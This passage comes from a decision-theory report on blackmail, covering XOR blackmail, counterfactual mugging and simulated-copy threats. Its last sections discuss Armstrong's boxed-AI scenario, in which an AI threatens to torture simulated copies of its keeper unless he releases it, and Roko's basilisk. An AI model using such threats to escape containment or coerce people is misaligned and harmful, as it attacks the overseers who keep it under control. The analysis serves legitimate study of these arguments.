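Another participant in the LessWrong discussion saw two ways to read the reply. On the first, predicting a person creates a second conscious mind, and the target can't tell which of the two they are. But a blackmailer might predict that someone will pay just from noticing that they look nervous, and that hardly creates a new mind. On the second, the imagined target has no experiences, and the person holding the letter has to wonder whether they exist at all. The participant thought that person could be certain they exist, since anyone who can wonder about it does. Dxu had admitted that an imagined target might have no point of view, and compared describing one to writing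 fiction. The comparison is a fair way to explain how the prediction depends on the target's response, but it gives a real target no reason to think they might be the fictional one.

Another difficulty with the conscious-simulation reading is that it may make FDT unnecessary. If the agent might be a simulation and cares about the real person, then refusing can cause the blackmailer to leave that person alone, and a CDT agent can take this into account. Whether a CDT agent pays in the $1 case depends on what it expects itself to do. Suppose the simulation is perfect and the agent expects to pay. The agent is then as likely to be the real target as the simulation. Refusing would save the real target $1 if the agent is the simulation, but would cost an extra $999,999 if the agent is real, so it pays.

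Now suppose the agent expects to refuse. No refuser receives a real demand, so it concludes that it is the simulation. If it paid, the blackmailer would go on to threaten the real target, who would refuse and face ruin, so the agent refuses. Whether a CDT agent expects to pay or to refuse, it then does what it expected, and it cannot choose between the two expectations from doubt about being a simulation alone.

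*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's thinking very accurately. If the predictor only sorts people into categories, the paper favors CDT. It leaves open whether FDT wins in any intermediate case, where the simulation is too accurate to count as sorting but not accurate enough to be conscious. A human blackmailer who knows her victim well may be running such an intermediate simulation, or may only be sorting.

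### Making the bad outcome inconsistent

A second reply is that Schwarz's case cannot arise. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion called it contradictory, because a perfect predictor never threatens someone who would refuse, and said that a theory need not perform well in impossible situations. Others pointed out that Schwarz had made his blackmailer fallible, and that people do sometimes make the mistake of blackmailing someone who is known to refuse.

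Soares has a more careful version, in which all decisions create contradictions. In the exchange MIRI published, he observes that a deterministic agent considers several acts but will perform only one, so a complete enough description of the world would rule out the others. Programmers write a program that compares its options so that it would be contradictory for the program to return a bad one.

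He illustrates this with an agent that can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it normally would, in which case it must also pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. The problem includes the assumption that the agent knows it will take the $100 only if a ray has struck it. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean it had been hit, leaving it $900 worse off, so it takes the $1, and the assumption holds. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, so for them the assumption is false. How an agent chooses therefore helps determine which bad situations anyone can put it in.

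Soares applies the idea to predictors as well. To work out how a target would respond to a letter, a blackmailer has to imagine the target holding one, before she knows whether that scene can become real. If the target would refuse, the scene cannot become real. Nobody ever sees this happen, because the real world never contains a contradiction. Soares sums this up: "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked".

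This explains well why a refuser facing a perfect predictor should not worry that refusal looks absurd. It helps less with the target in Schwarz's case. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in ten million, a refuser can receive a letter through bad luck, without any contradiction. Soares could answer that making bad outcomes very unlikely is nearly as good as making them impossible, and he does say that this is part of the aim. But that argument again depends on counting the people the blackmailer left alone, and Schwarz thinks the target has no reason to count them.

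### Refusal as a kept promise

The proposal to read FDT as a theory of commitment is an attempt to satisfy both sides. Decision theory still determines which acts are rational, while a separate study covers what people should bind their future selves to do, including things that will be irrational when the time comes. On this view, a target who refuses the $1 demand is keeping a commitment made by her earlier self. She need not believe that refusing changes the past or is in her interest now.

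The writer who proposed this applies it to Bomb, imagining an agent who weeps, rages at the predictor and reaches for the safe box but cannot take it. The agent takes Left because it long ago committed to doing whatever it would have wanted to commit to, and it cannot bear to betray that commitment. Whether a real person could do this is a question for psychology. People do get up early because they decided to the night before, which is some evidence that a decision alone can bind them, but a commitment to burn to death would be harder to keep.

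Soares says in the MIRI exchange that he has made such a commitment and can simply act on it. He acknowledges that following the correct decision theory might take more willpower than some people have, as following a correct moral theory might.

The commitment reading makes refusal easier to understand and comes close to MacAskill's view that a good disposition can produce an irrational act. The two views differ when the target finds that she can break the commitment after all. MacAskill would presumably tell her to break it and pay, but on the commitment reading she would be wrong to do so.

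The commitment reading is hardest to defend when the target never committed to anything, for example because she first heard of FDT an hour after the demand arrived. She can ask why she should lose everything she has over a promise she never made. Answering her requires the premise that Burgess and Joyce reject.

### When refusing is fatal

A LessWrong post changes the mechanical blackmail case so that the blackmailer's program casts a curse that kills both her and the target unless the target sends $1,000 within 24 hours. The rest of the case is unchanged, including the blackmailer's perfect predictions. The writer objects that an FDT agent who receives the letter dies for the sake of a policy that can no longer benefit her.

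As the writer acknowledges, this can happen only if the predictor sometimes errs. The break-even rule then applies, and a policy of refusing means accepting a small risk of death to save $1,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much someone values their life, which FDT by itself does not determine. At an error rate of one in 10,000, someone who would take the same risk in a dangerous job for an extra $1,000 has reason to adopt the policy, while someone who would not should pay.

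A person who would not accept any added risk of death for any amount of money will pay whenever the error rate is above zero. Anyone who learned this and could make a believable threat could take all that person's money and then demand obedience. A commenter on the post called this a worse security flaw than being willing to carry out a fatal refusal. The objection is weaker if the curse can work only once, a condition another commenter suggested adding, but a single threat could still cost the person everything they own.

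The post also claims that taking this sort of reasoning seriously has contributed to real deaths. Other participants disputed this, asking for evidence and suggesting other causes. The discussion did not establish that decision theory was responsible.

In a related case from the same discussion, an emperor enjoys watching his bear chase and kill people. A captive cannot outrun the bear but has a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging among the trees. The emperor would rather free anyone who won't run, because an easy kill spoils the bear's training. The captive shouts that he will stand still. The emperor, who reads faces with 99% accuracy, looks at him, says that the captive will run, and opens the cage. This fits the working definition of blackmail if one treats running as the emperor's demand, since the emperor has no reason to release the bear on someone he knows will stand still.

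Once the bear is loose, the captive has a 25% chance of surviving if he runs and none if he stands still, so a CDT agent runs. An FDT agent compares how captives with each policy fare from the start. Suppose the emperor correctly predicts 99% of runners and 99% of standers. He releases the bear on 99% of runners, a quarter of whom escape, and mistakenly frees the other 1%, so a runner survives 25.75% of the time. He frees 99% of standers and the bear kills the rest, so a stander survives 99% of the time. An FDT agent therefore stands still, even after the bear has been released.

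The argument's doubtful assumption is that the emperor predicts both kinds of captive equally well. If 99 captives in 100 would run, an emperor who predicted "run" every time would be right 99% of the time while releasing the bear on every captive who would have stood. Standing would then mean certain death, while running would give a 25% chance of survival. One commenter also questioned what could give the captive such confidence. He would need to know how accurately the emperor predicts people who feel as determined to stand as he does, including what the people the emperor freed would have done if the bear had come.

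Standing can be the better policy even if the emperor is not especially accurate. If he releases the bear on 99% of runners, standers do better as long as he releases it on fewer than 74.25% of them. This limit is much looser than the one-in-a-million limit for the $1 demand, because running from the bear is so dangerous that a captive who does it loses, on average, three-quarters of what he could lose.

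## XOR blackmail: a letter that extracts money without threatening anything

In XOR blackmail, a predictor can use a letter to get money out of an EDT agent without anyone arranging any harm. A homeowner has heard that his house may have termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether it does, and predicts whether he would pay if she sent him a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two statements is true: "the house has termites" and "the owner will pay". The letter explains this procedure but doesn't reveal which statement is true. For simplicity, we assume that her predictions are always right.

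"XOR" is programmers' shorthand for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. There are four possibilities:

| Does the house have termites? | Would the owner pay if he got the letter? | How many statements are true? | Does she send the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two | No |
| Yes | No | One | Yes |
| No | Yes | One | Yes |
| No | No | None | No |

An owner holding the letter must be in one of the two middle rows. If he pays, his house is sound, and if he refuses, it has termites.

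In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this problem blackmail because the predictor didn't put the termites there. It also falls outside this report's working definition, because the predictor arranges no harm. Refusing to pay the mechanical blackmailer keeps her from starting her program, but nothing the owner decides can protect his house from termites.

### Why an EDT agent pays

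An owner who follows EDT pays once he has received the letter, because paying would mean that he has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing would mean that he has termites and loses $1,000,000.

David Lewis called this sort of behaviour an irrational policy of "managing the news". The simple argument for it is that someone who wants to know how well off he will be if he pays should consider only the situations in which he pays, and if he pays after getting the letter, the house is always sound. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but admit that it isn't clearly irrational when put in these abstract terms.

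The advice looks worse in the original version of the case, which Soares and Fallenstein called Evidential Blackmail. A trading system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher sends it a message on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million. An EDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million. But paying doesn't make a scandal any less likely, so the policy of paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for refusing.

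The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares says that the problem works with 99% accuracy, and probably with 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. Suppose that half of all houses have termites and that the predictor is 51% accurate for both payers and refusers. An owner who receives the letter then has a 49% chance of termites if he pays and a 51% chance if he refuses. Under EDT, his expected loss is $491,000 if he pays and $510,000 if he refuses, so he pays.

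EDT's defenders have a standard answer to some cases of this kind, the tickle defence. It was a response to a problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that a person can notice the craving, or "tickle", before deciding. The craving is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence.

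Soares and Fallenstein designed their case so that this defence would fail. Suppose the homeowner knows his own mind well enough to be almost certain that he will pay. When the letter arrives, he can infer that his house is almost certainly sound. But to evaluate refusing, he has to suppose that he is someone who refuses, and such people get the letter only when they have termites, so refusing still looks like terrible news. Yudkowsky and Soares add that he would refuse only if he were completely certain that he wouldn't pay, because EDT cannot evaluate an act with zero probability.

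This argument assumes that the predictor correctly predicts what the owner finally does. If she only detected an inclination that he could also detect in himself, the tickle defence would work. An owner who noticed that he was inclined to pay could infer from the letter that his house was sound, and changing his mind would not be evidence against that. A predictor with 51% accuracy may well work like this, so a self-aware EDT agent may be safer from mediocre predictors than the calculation above suggests.

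### Why CDT and FDT agents refuse

A CDT agent refuses to pay because the house either already has termites or doesn't, and paying can't change that. Either way, paying leaves the owner $1,000 poorer.

An FDT agent agrees that paying can't affect the termites, but it thinks its decision function affects whether the letter comes. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by imagining that each agent has refused to pay, has termites, and is asked what would have happened if it had paid. The CDT agent answers that it would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, but it would still have had termites.

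To compare the two policies, let *p* be the probability of termites. A payer with termites gets no letter and loses $1,000,000, and a payer without them gets the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser loses $1,000,000 if he has termites and nothing otherwise. The expected losses are:

Payer: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

Refuser: *p* × $1,000,000

If *p* is 0.5, the payer expects to lose $500,500 and the refuser $500,000. Refusing is better whenever the house has any chance of being sound. Unlike mechanical blackmail, XOR blackmail has no break-even error rate. A less accurate predictor sends more letters to the wrong people, but termites stay equally common among payers and refusers, so an FDT agent refuses however accurate the predictor is.

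*Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates that a payer with termites loses $1,001,000. This wrongly includes the $1,000 payment, since a payer with termites never receives the letter. The mistake overstates the cost of paying but doesn't change which policy is better.

Levinstein and Soares use the termite case as their main evidence against EDT. In this case, CDT and FDT both disagree with EDT. Newcomb's problem would not have worked as evidence, because FDT agrees with EDT there and many philosophers think both are wrong. FDT's agreement with EDT in one problem and with CDT in the other also helps show that it is a separate theory. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that some readers will still be tempted to pay, and hope that FDT's analysis will remove the temptation.

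Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange granted that never paying is the best plan at the outset, but thought that paying was best once the letter had come, since anyone who pays must turn out to have no termites. Soares replied that a refuser either gets the letter and has termites, or gets no letter and has no termites. A payer either gets the letter and has no termites, or gets no letter and has termites. An owner can choose which pair of outcomes applies to him, but he can't change how likely termites are. Paying $1,000 therefore only ensures that the letter will never come when he has termites.

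### How the predictor makes her money

Suppose 10,000 owners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 1% of the houses in each group have termites. The predictor inspects every house and follows her rule.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters to houses with termites | 0 | 100 |
| Letters to sound houses | 9,900 | 0 |
| Money the predictor collects | $9.9 million | $0 |

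Payers who get a letter have sound houses and lose $1,000, while refusers who get one have termites and lose $1,000,000. Someone who looked only at the people holding letters would conclude that paying is better. The losses are the same with the mechanical blackmailer, but in that case refusing leads to the harm. Here, the losses differ only because of how the predictor chose which houses to write to.

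Yudkowsky and Soares say that the blackmailer can get money from an EDT agent with "cleverly-crafted items of good news". She profits by making the arrival of the news depend on how the target will respond to it. The scheme would work with any fact that the target cares enough about and that she can discover first. As Yudkowsky points out in *termite dilemma*, she can check which of the EDT agents in town have no termites and write to all of them. She has little reason to write to anyone who would refuse, except perhaps to keep up her reputation for honesty. If she does write to a refuser, he learns for free that he has termites.

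### Defences of ordinary EDT

One commenter on the LessWrong page *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* compares blackmail to thugs beating up followers of CDT. The victims would do badly, but that would be no argument against CDT. The comparison doesn't fit the termite case, which is a fair problem because an EDT agent could keep its money by refusing. The commenter also notes that victims of ransomware, which locks a computer's files, often pay and are glad they did. But paying may get their files back, whereas the homeowner's payment does nothing for his house.

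Another possible defence of EDT is that a predictor like this is too exotic to matter. Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they also offer a case without such a predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light flash red or green. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round, and he knows that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

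When John sees a red light, he has a 90% chance of being tortured if he is someone who doesn't pay. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the light himself, so it is weaker evidence, and the chance is between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent therefore pays to make its warning light less informative. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar, because nothing John does can change how the coin landed.

The argument relies on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers think instead that a person who may be having the same experience twice should learn from it only that the experience happens at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that, on this second view, paying doesn't make torture seem less likely, so an EDT agent would keep the dollar too.

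The same dispute affects a defence of EDT in the termite case. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that a target who may be a simulation should reason from a more impartial position, which brings EDT closer to an updateless theory.

Whether this stops him paying depends on how he treats the letter as evidence. Suppose the prior chance of termites is one-half, and the predictor always simulates the owner reading the letter once before she decides whether to send it. If he would pay, there is one reader when the house has termites, the simulated one, and two when it doesn't. If he counts each reader separately, he puts the chance of termites at one-third if he pays and two-thirds if he refuses, so he still pays. If he instead learns only that someone in his position is reading the letter, he learns nothing, because the simulation always reads it. The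 chance of termites is then one-half whatever he does, so he refuses.

### Choosing a policy before the letter comes

An EDT agent can avoid the problem more reliably by choosing its policy before it receives any letter. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) calls this updateless EDT. At that stage, being an owner who pays is not evidence of termites, which are equally common among payers and refusers. The agent therefore compares the two expected losses given earlier and decides to refuse. Demski had long thought XOR blackmail was the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. But someone who plans to adopt an updateless theory anyway can refuse the letter using either causal or evidential reasoning, so for them the case no longer favours CDT.

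The agent does have to choose a whole policy. The Alignment Forum post *conditioning on conditionals* considers an EDT agent that ignores its observation when assigning probabilities but still chooses one act at a time. To evaluate paying, the agent has to suppose that "if the letter comes, I pay" is true and adjust its other beliefs to fit. There is more than one way to do this, and the post's preferred method leaves the probability of the observation unchanged. An agent using this method pays when it gets the termite letter, because it treats the letter as equally likely whether or not it would pay, and so sees paying only as a sign that the house is sound. The post acknowledges that such an agent believes it can never affect how likely its observations are. It suggests making the same supposition about the copy of the agent in the predictor's head, but calls this unsatisfying because the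 agent would have to know in advance where all its copies were.

Even choosing a whole policy doesn't prevent every case of managing the news. Demski describes a population of robots, half of which enjoy smoking. A hunter destroys all the robots that enjoy it, whether or not they smoke. Each robot acts on its preferences but can't inspect them, so smoking would be evidence that it was about to die. Smoke-loving robots that follow EDT therefore mostly abstain, though this doesn't save them, while those that follow CDT smoke and enjoy it. Choosing a policy earlier doesn't help, because the robots already didn't know whether they enjoyed smoking. Demski admits that this is a bad way to design a robot, but thinks it is a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

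## Counterfactual blackmail: threats about events that did not happen and about simulated copies

The termite letter extracts money from EDT agents but not from agents that choose a whole policy in advance. Other schemes work only on agents that choose a policy in advance. They are based on a problem called counterfactual mugging, in which nobody makes a threat and the target's only reason to pay is a prize it has already missed.

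### Paying for a prize that is already lost

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, a predictor that is honest and never wrong. Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks a woman for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

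Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A UDT agent therefore pays. So does an FDT agent that uses the equation given earlier, because the equation still counts what would have happened on heads. CDT and EDT agents keep their money. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts for CDT, EDT and UDT, but finds no definite answer in timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT.

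Nesov himself raises the main objection, that the coin has already landed, and rules out some easy ways around it. The woman could not have bound herself to pay, because she first hears of the game after the toss. She also can't hope that another version of her collects the prize in a parallel world, because the coin lands tails in nearly all of them. People who leave the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem almost always go home with a million, whereas everyone who pays Omega on tails goes home $100 poorer.

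One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay." The commenter argued that anyone hearing this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter was not persuaded, because he already knew he had lost the toss. People have the same disagreement about useful dispositions and rational acts over Bomb, but here the stakes are low enough that paying seems merely odd.

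A more everyday version involves a lottery with two tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Most people would feel they owed it to him. But Bob is a friend who may do you other favours, and he would presumably have given you the winnings without first predicting whether you would repay him for a losing ticket. The example shows that people will pay for a gamble after it has lost, but they may be doing it for the sake of the friendship.

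Defenders of paying have a better argument about future muggings. Someone choosing a policy today for every mugging they might face would choose to pay, since that policy is worth $4,950 per mugging on average before the toss. Even a CDT agent would agree, as long as Omega had not yet made its predictions. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, a critic accepted this but asked about a mugging that had already happened when the agent first considered the question. The defender replied that an agent may reasonably refuse some muggings before it settles on a policy, but should not go on refusing forever. This is a large concession, because the woman in Nesov's story faces only one mugging and had no earlier chance to consider it. It also leaves open what a reasoner with limited time should treat as already settled.

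Two LessWrong writers independently devised a variant in which paying helps the person who pays. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid on the other result. A person who would pay either way always gains $9,900, while one who would refuse either way gets nothing. So an agent that ignores what it would have done on the other result can end up with less money.

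A commenter objected that this doesn't carry over to the original problem. In the variant, the agent's answers on heads and tails are probably the same, so the agent can enrich itself by paying, much as an FDT agent cooperates with its twin. In Nesov's problem, paying enriches nobody who exists. The objection seems right. The variant shows that an agent should sometimes consider results it knows didn't happen, but not that it should make sacrifices to improve them.

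The updateless argument also depends on which predictors the agent expected to meet. Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better if *p* is below about 33%. The commenter who first calculated this threshold got 31% because they mistakenly entered the $100 payment as $1,000.

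Defenders of paying reply that a person standing in front of Omega has good evidence that Omega exists and none that No-mega does. But if the agent must ignore the evidence that the coin landed tails, it needs a reason to use the evidence that Omega exists. One answer is that the agent can consider the policy "pay if Omega asks" and see, without updating on the request, that Omega is much more likely to ask in worlds that contain Omega. The agent still needs prior probabilities for the different predictors, and a blackmailer can exploit any uncertainty about them.

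### Turning the prize into a fine

Counterfactual mugging becomes a threat if the predictor replaces the prize with a fine. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fines the target $10,000 unless it predicts that the target would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks for the $100. CDT and EDT agents refuse because they are then in no danger of a fine.

A UDT agent needs to know why the predictor is running the scheme. The predictor may follow a fixed rule, tossing the coin and fining would-be refusers on heads whatever its targets are like. Or it may be after the money, in which case it runs the scheme only on people it predicts will pay. For simplicity, assume that its predictions are perfect. The expected losses before the toss are:

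| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is fixed | $50 | $5,000 |
| The scheme runs only on predicted payers | $50 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays if it knows that the rule is fixed, and refuses if it knows that the predictor picks out payers. Now let *c* be its credence, before it hears any demand, that the rule is fixed. Paying costs $50 in either case, while refusing costs $5,000 × *c*. Refusing is therefore better only if

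$5,000 × *c* < $50, or *c* < 1%.

This is the same break-even rule as in the mechanical blackmail case, with *c* as the error rate, because a predictor that follows a fixed rule applies the scheme to every agent that refuses.

The credence can also be read as the share of predictors with a fixed rule among those that would run the scheme on a payer. Refusing is better if there are more than 99 opportunists for every predictor with a fixed rule. If people start paying whenever a demand seems to come from a fixed rule, more opportunists may make such demands, until refusing is the better policy again. An agent should therefore use the share it would face as a known payer, which may be much lower than the share in a world where nobody pays.

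This is hard because a payer can't tell a fixed-rule predictor from an opportunist. In both cases, the coin lands tails, and the predictor demands $100 and says that it would have fined a refuser on heads. A refuser would learn more from a demand, since only a fixed-rule predictor would approach it. But the refuser can't use this by planning to pay if a demand arrives, because that plan would make it a payer, and opportunists would predict this.

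An opportunist therefore gains by making its threat look like a fixed rule. It might publish the rule, give it an official name, or have a machine collect the money. If this raises the target's credence *c* from 0.5% to 2%, the target switches from refusing to paying. A more convincing display also lets the opportunist demand more, because the target will pay up to $10,000 × *c*, which is $200 at 2% and $2,000 at 20%. A CDT agent that hears of the scheme only after the coin lands tails will never pay, however official the rule looks, because paying can no longer prevent a loss.

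An opportunist who is willing to lie can skip the coin toss and tell every target that the coin landed tails. Payers then lose $100 every time instead of half the time. Paying costs $50 × *c* + $100 × (1 − *c*), so refusing becomes the better policy when *c* is below about 2%. Nesov avoided this complication by making Omega honest, but blackmailers are rarely known to be honest.

In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, one commenter proposed asking what the other party would do if it didn't think its target could respond to incentives. This test is much like the working definition of blackmail, and it separates the two cases correctly, but applying it requires knowing the answer, which an opportunist has reason to hide.

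A reliable record of refusers who lost $10,000 on heads would suggest that whoever runs the scheme follows a fixed rule. This evidence is harder to fake, because an opportunist that predicts perfectly never runs the scheme on refusers and so never fines anyone. A UDT agent can use such a record by adopting the policy "pay if the record shows fines, otherwise refuse". An opportunist could respond by fining a few refusers for show, at some loss to itself. It could also stop choosing its targets and bind itself to the rule, but then it would actually be following the rule, and the target would need a different reply.

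### Whether the person being asked is real

As in the $1 blackmail case, the person being asked to pay may be a conscious simulation that Omega runs to predict what the woman would do on tails. A CDT agent that cares about the real woman then has a reason to pay, because the simulation's payment earns her $10,000.

Suppose Omega runs one simulation, and only if the coin lands heads. When the woman is asked to pay, she is then equally likely to be the real woman after tails or the simulated one after heads. Paying has a 50% chance of costing $100 and a 50% chance of earning $10,000, as in the updateless calculation.

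The agreement disappears if Omega runs more simulations. One commenter imagined a worse deal, in which Omega asks for $101 and offers a prize of only $100. Paying loses 50 cents on average, so a UDT agent refuses. But suppose that Omega runs two simulations instead of one. An agent that counts each possible version of itself equally now thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being a simulation. If it also thinks its own payment would be enough to earn the prize, it values paying at

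$100 × 2/3 − $101 × 1/3 = $33,

and accepts a losing deal. Part of the mistake is that both simulations take credit for the same $100. Even so, the number of times that Omega repeats a calculation should not affect whether the deal is worth taking, and in the updateless calculation it does not.

Threats by simulators rely on this sort of counting. The philosopher Adam Elga discusses a villain called Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him with experiences just like his own, and that its makers will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so ought to surrender. Dr. Evil could object that he feels certain he is the original, much as Schwarz objects to the suggestion that the blackmail victim may be imaginary, but the duplicate would feel just as certain and be wrong.

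### The AI in the box

In 2010 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described a similar threat on LessWrong. An AI is shut in a box, meaning it can affect the outside world only by talking to its keeper, Dave. It threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for what will feel like a thousand years unless he lets it out. When Dave doesn't care, the AI adds that it will put all the copies in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and will torture only those that decide not to release it. It then asks how sure he is that he is outside the box.

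If there are *N* copies and Dave counts every version of himself equally, his chance of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1). This is 50% with one copy, 99% with 99 copies, and more than 99.9999% with several million. By adding copies, the AI can bring this chance as close to 100% as it likes, provided it has enough computing power and Dave believes it.

Let *T* be how bad Dave thinks his own torture would be, and *L* how bad he thinks it would be to release the AI. If he is a copy, refusing costs him *T*, and agreeing costs nothing because a copy can't release anything. If he is the original, refusing costs nothing and agreeing costs *L*. His expected losses are therefore:

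Refuse: *T* × *N*/(*N* + 1)

Agree: *L* × 1/(*N* + 1)

A CDT agent with these concerns agrees if *N* × *T* is greater than *L*. Even if it thinks releasing the AI would be a million times as bad as its own torture, just over a million copies are enough to make it agree. The original reasons the same way, so it opens the box.

This calculation treats the other versions' answers as fixed, although perfect copies all give the same answer. If Dave's decision function returns "agree", the original releases the AI, even if the Dave who is deciding is a copy. An FDT agent therefore counts the whole of *L* against agreeing. If it cares only about its own suffering and the outside world, it refuses whenever releasing the AI would be worse than its own torture, however many copies there are. If it cares about every copy as much as itself, it weighs *N* × *T* against *L*, and the torture of enough copies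 can outweigh the danger of release.

The AI creates the copies of Dave to get out, so if it knows that he would refuse, it has nothing to gain by creating them. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky said that he would always press the reset button in such a situation and so would never find himself in it. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would also know that the threat was useless. It might have to run one copy to learn this, but it would have no reason to run millions or to torture any of them.

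Wei Dai pointed out that the AI could predict Dave's answer and torture the copies before the conversation, so pressing reset would be too late to stop it. Yudkowsky's reply still applies, because an AI that wants only to escape has no more reason to torture a refuser's copies before the conversation than after it.

The reply does depend on the AI's motives and accuracy, however. Let *e* be the probability that the AI tortures the copies of someone who would refuse, and let *q* now be the probability that it makes the threat to someone who would agree. If Dave cares about each copy as much as about himself, refusing is the better policy when

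*e* × *N* × *T* < *q* × *L*.

The AI chooses *N*. If *L* is a thousand times *T*, *q* is 1 and there are a million copies, Dave should refuse only if *e* is below 0.1%. With a billion copies, the limit is one in a million. Unlike the mechanical blackmailer, who could threaten only to reveal the scandal she knew about, a threatener that can copy people can easily increase the harm. A refuser who cares about all the copies is safe only from threateners that almost never make mistakes and almost never torture for its own sake.

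Another participant considered an AI that enjoys torture and would have tortured the copies anyway. If this AI asks for something in return for stopping, it is offering a trade, as the vandal who hates the car's owner does, and accepting may be sensible. But Dave may be unable to tell its offer from blackmail.

Dave also has practical reasons to doubt the threat. The AI can learn very little about his brain from a text conversation, so it may be unable to make a copy that would reason as he does. He cannot check whether any copies exist. But one commenter devised a version that does not require copies of Dave. The AI says that if its keeper refuses, it will create millions of beings in much the same position, ask them the same question, and torture them whatever they answer. These beings need not resemble the keeper or even be human.

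This threat works on EDT agents. An agent that says no learns that the real keeper also said no, because the simulations exist only if the real keeper refused. It is then almost certainly one of the millions awaiting torture. An agent that says yes may still be the real keeper, so saying yes is better news. A CDT agent refuses, because saying yes can't save it if it is simulated and would free a hostile AI if it is real. The EDT agent makes the same kind of mistake as the homeowner who pays after getting the termite letter.

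Another defence is to outnumber the AI's copies. Dave resolves that if he ever builds a friendly superintelligence, he will have it simulate vast numbers of people in his present position and reward those who refuse. If he believes he will succeed, refusing makes it likely that he is about to be rewarded. The boxed AI has only one computer, so it can't run nearly as many copies. With *M* rewarded copies, each of whom gets a benefit *B*, the reward outweighs the threat if *M* × *B* is greater than *N* × *T*. As its author admitted, the plan works badly for anyone who thinks torture is much worse than any pleasure is good. It also requires far more than a policy of refusal does, because Dave must be confident that he will build a superintelligence, and his safety depends on who can run more copies.

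Someone could also escape the threat by not caring about simulated people. In a short story posted to LessWrong, aliens torture a trillion simulated humans and promise to stop if humanity marches its ten billion citizens into death camps. The general in charge goes back to bed. His assistant, who favours surrender because the simulated people outnumber the real ones, loses his job and has nightmares until an analyst offers to teach him how to change his preferences. A commenter asked why the story presents the assistant's concern for distant strangers as the problem, rather than the decision procedure that leads him to favour surrender. The distinction matters because an agent that stops caring about simulated people will also ignore them when nobody is making a threat, whereas an agent that refuses blackmail can still help them.

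### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a few months after Armstrong's post, a LessWrong user called Roko combined several of these ideas. According to the site's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, he argued that a sufficiently powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but not worked to bring it into existence, because people who foresaw the punishment would help build it sooner. The threat could reach only people who had thought of it, so reading the argument was supposedly dangerous. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

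Roko meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that an ideal AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would have after further moral progress. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Roko tried to base the objection on Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory. He thought that even a benevolent AI might punish people if fear of punishment brought it into existence sooner and so let it do more good.

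Yudkowsky removed the post and banned the topic from the site, so many people assumed that he believed the argument. He later explained that he had never thought it correct. He was shocked that someone would think they had discovered an idea that exposed its readers to torture, and then publish it. Another encyclopedia article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, reports that he came to regard the removal as "a huge mistake". It also quotes him as saying that a friendly AI would have essentially no chance of torturing people who hadn't helped it, and that under decision theories like his, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats".

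Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument too. Commenters objected that the AI would have no real reason to carry out the punishment, because it would already exist by the time it could torture anyone, and torture would use up resources without making it exist any earlier. A defender of the basilisk can reply that FDT agents sometimes act as they do because an earlier prediction depended on it, as when the traveller pays the driver after reaching the city. The AI might likewise torture people because their predictions of its behaviour had helped to create it.

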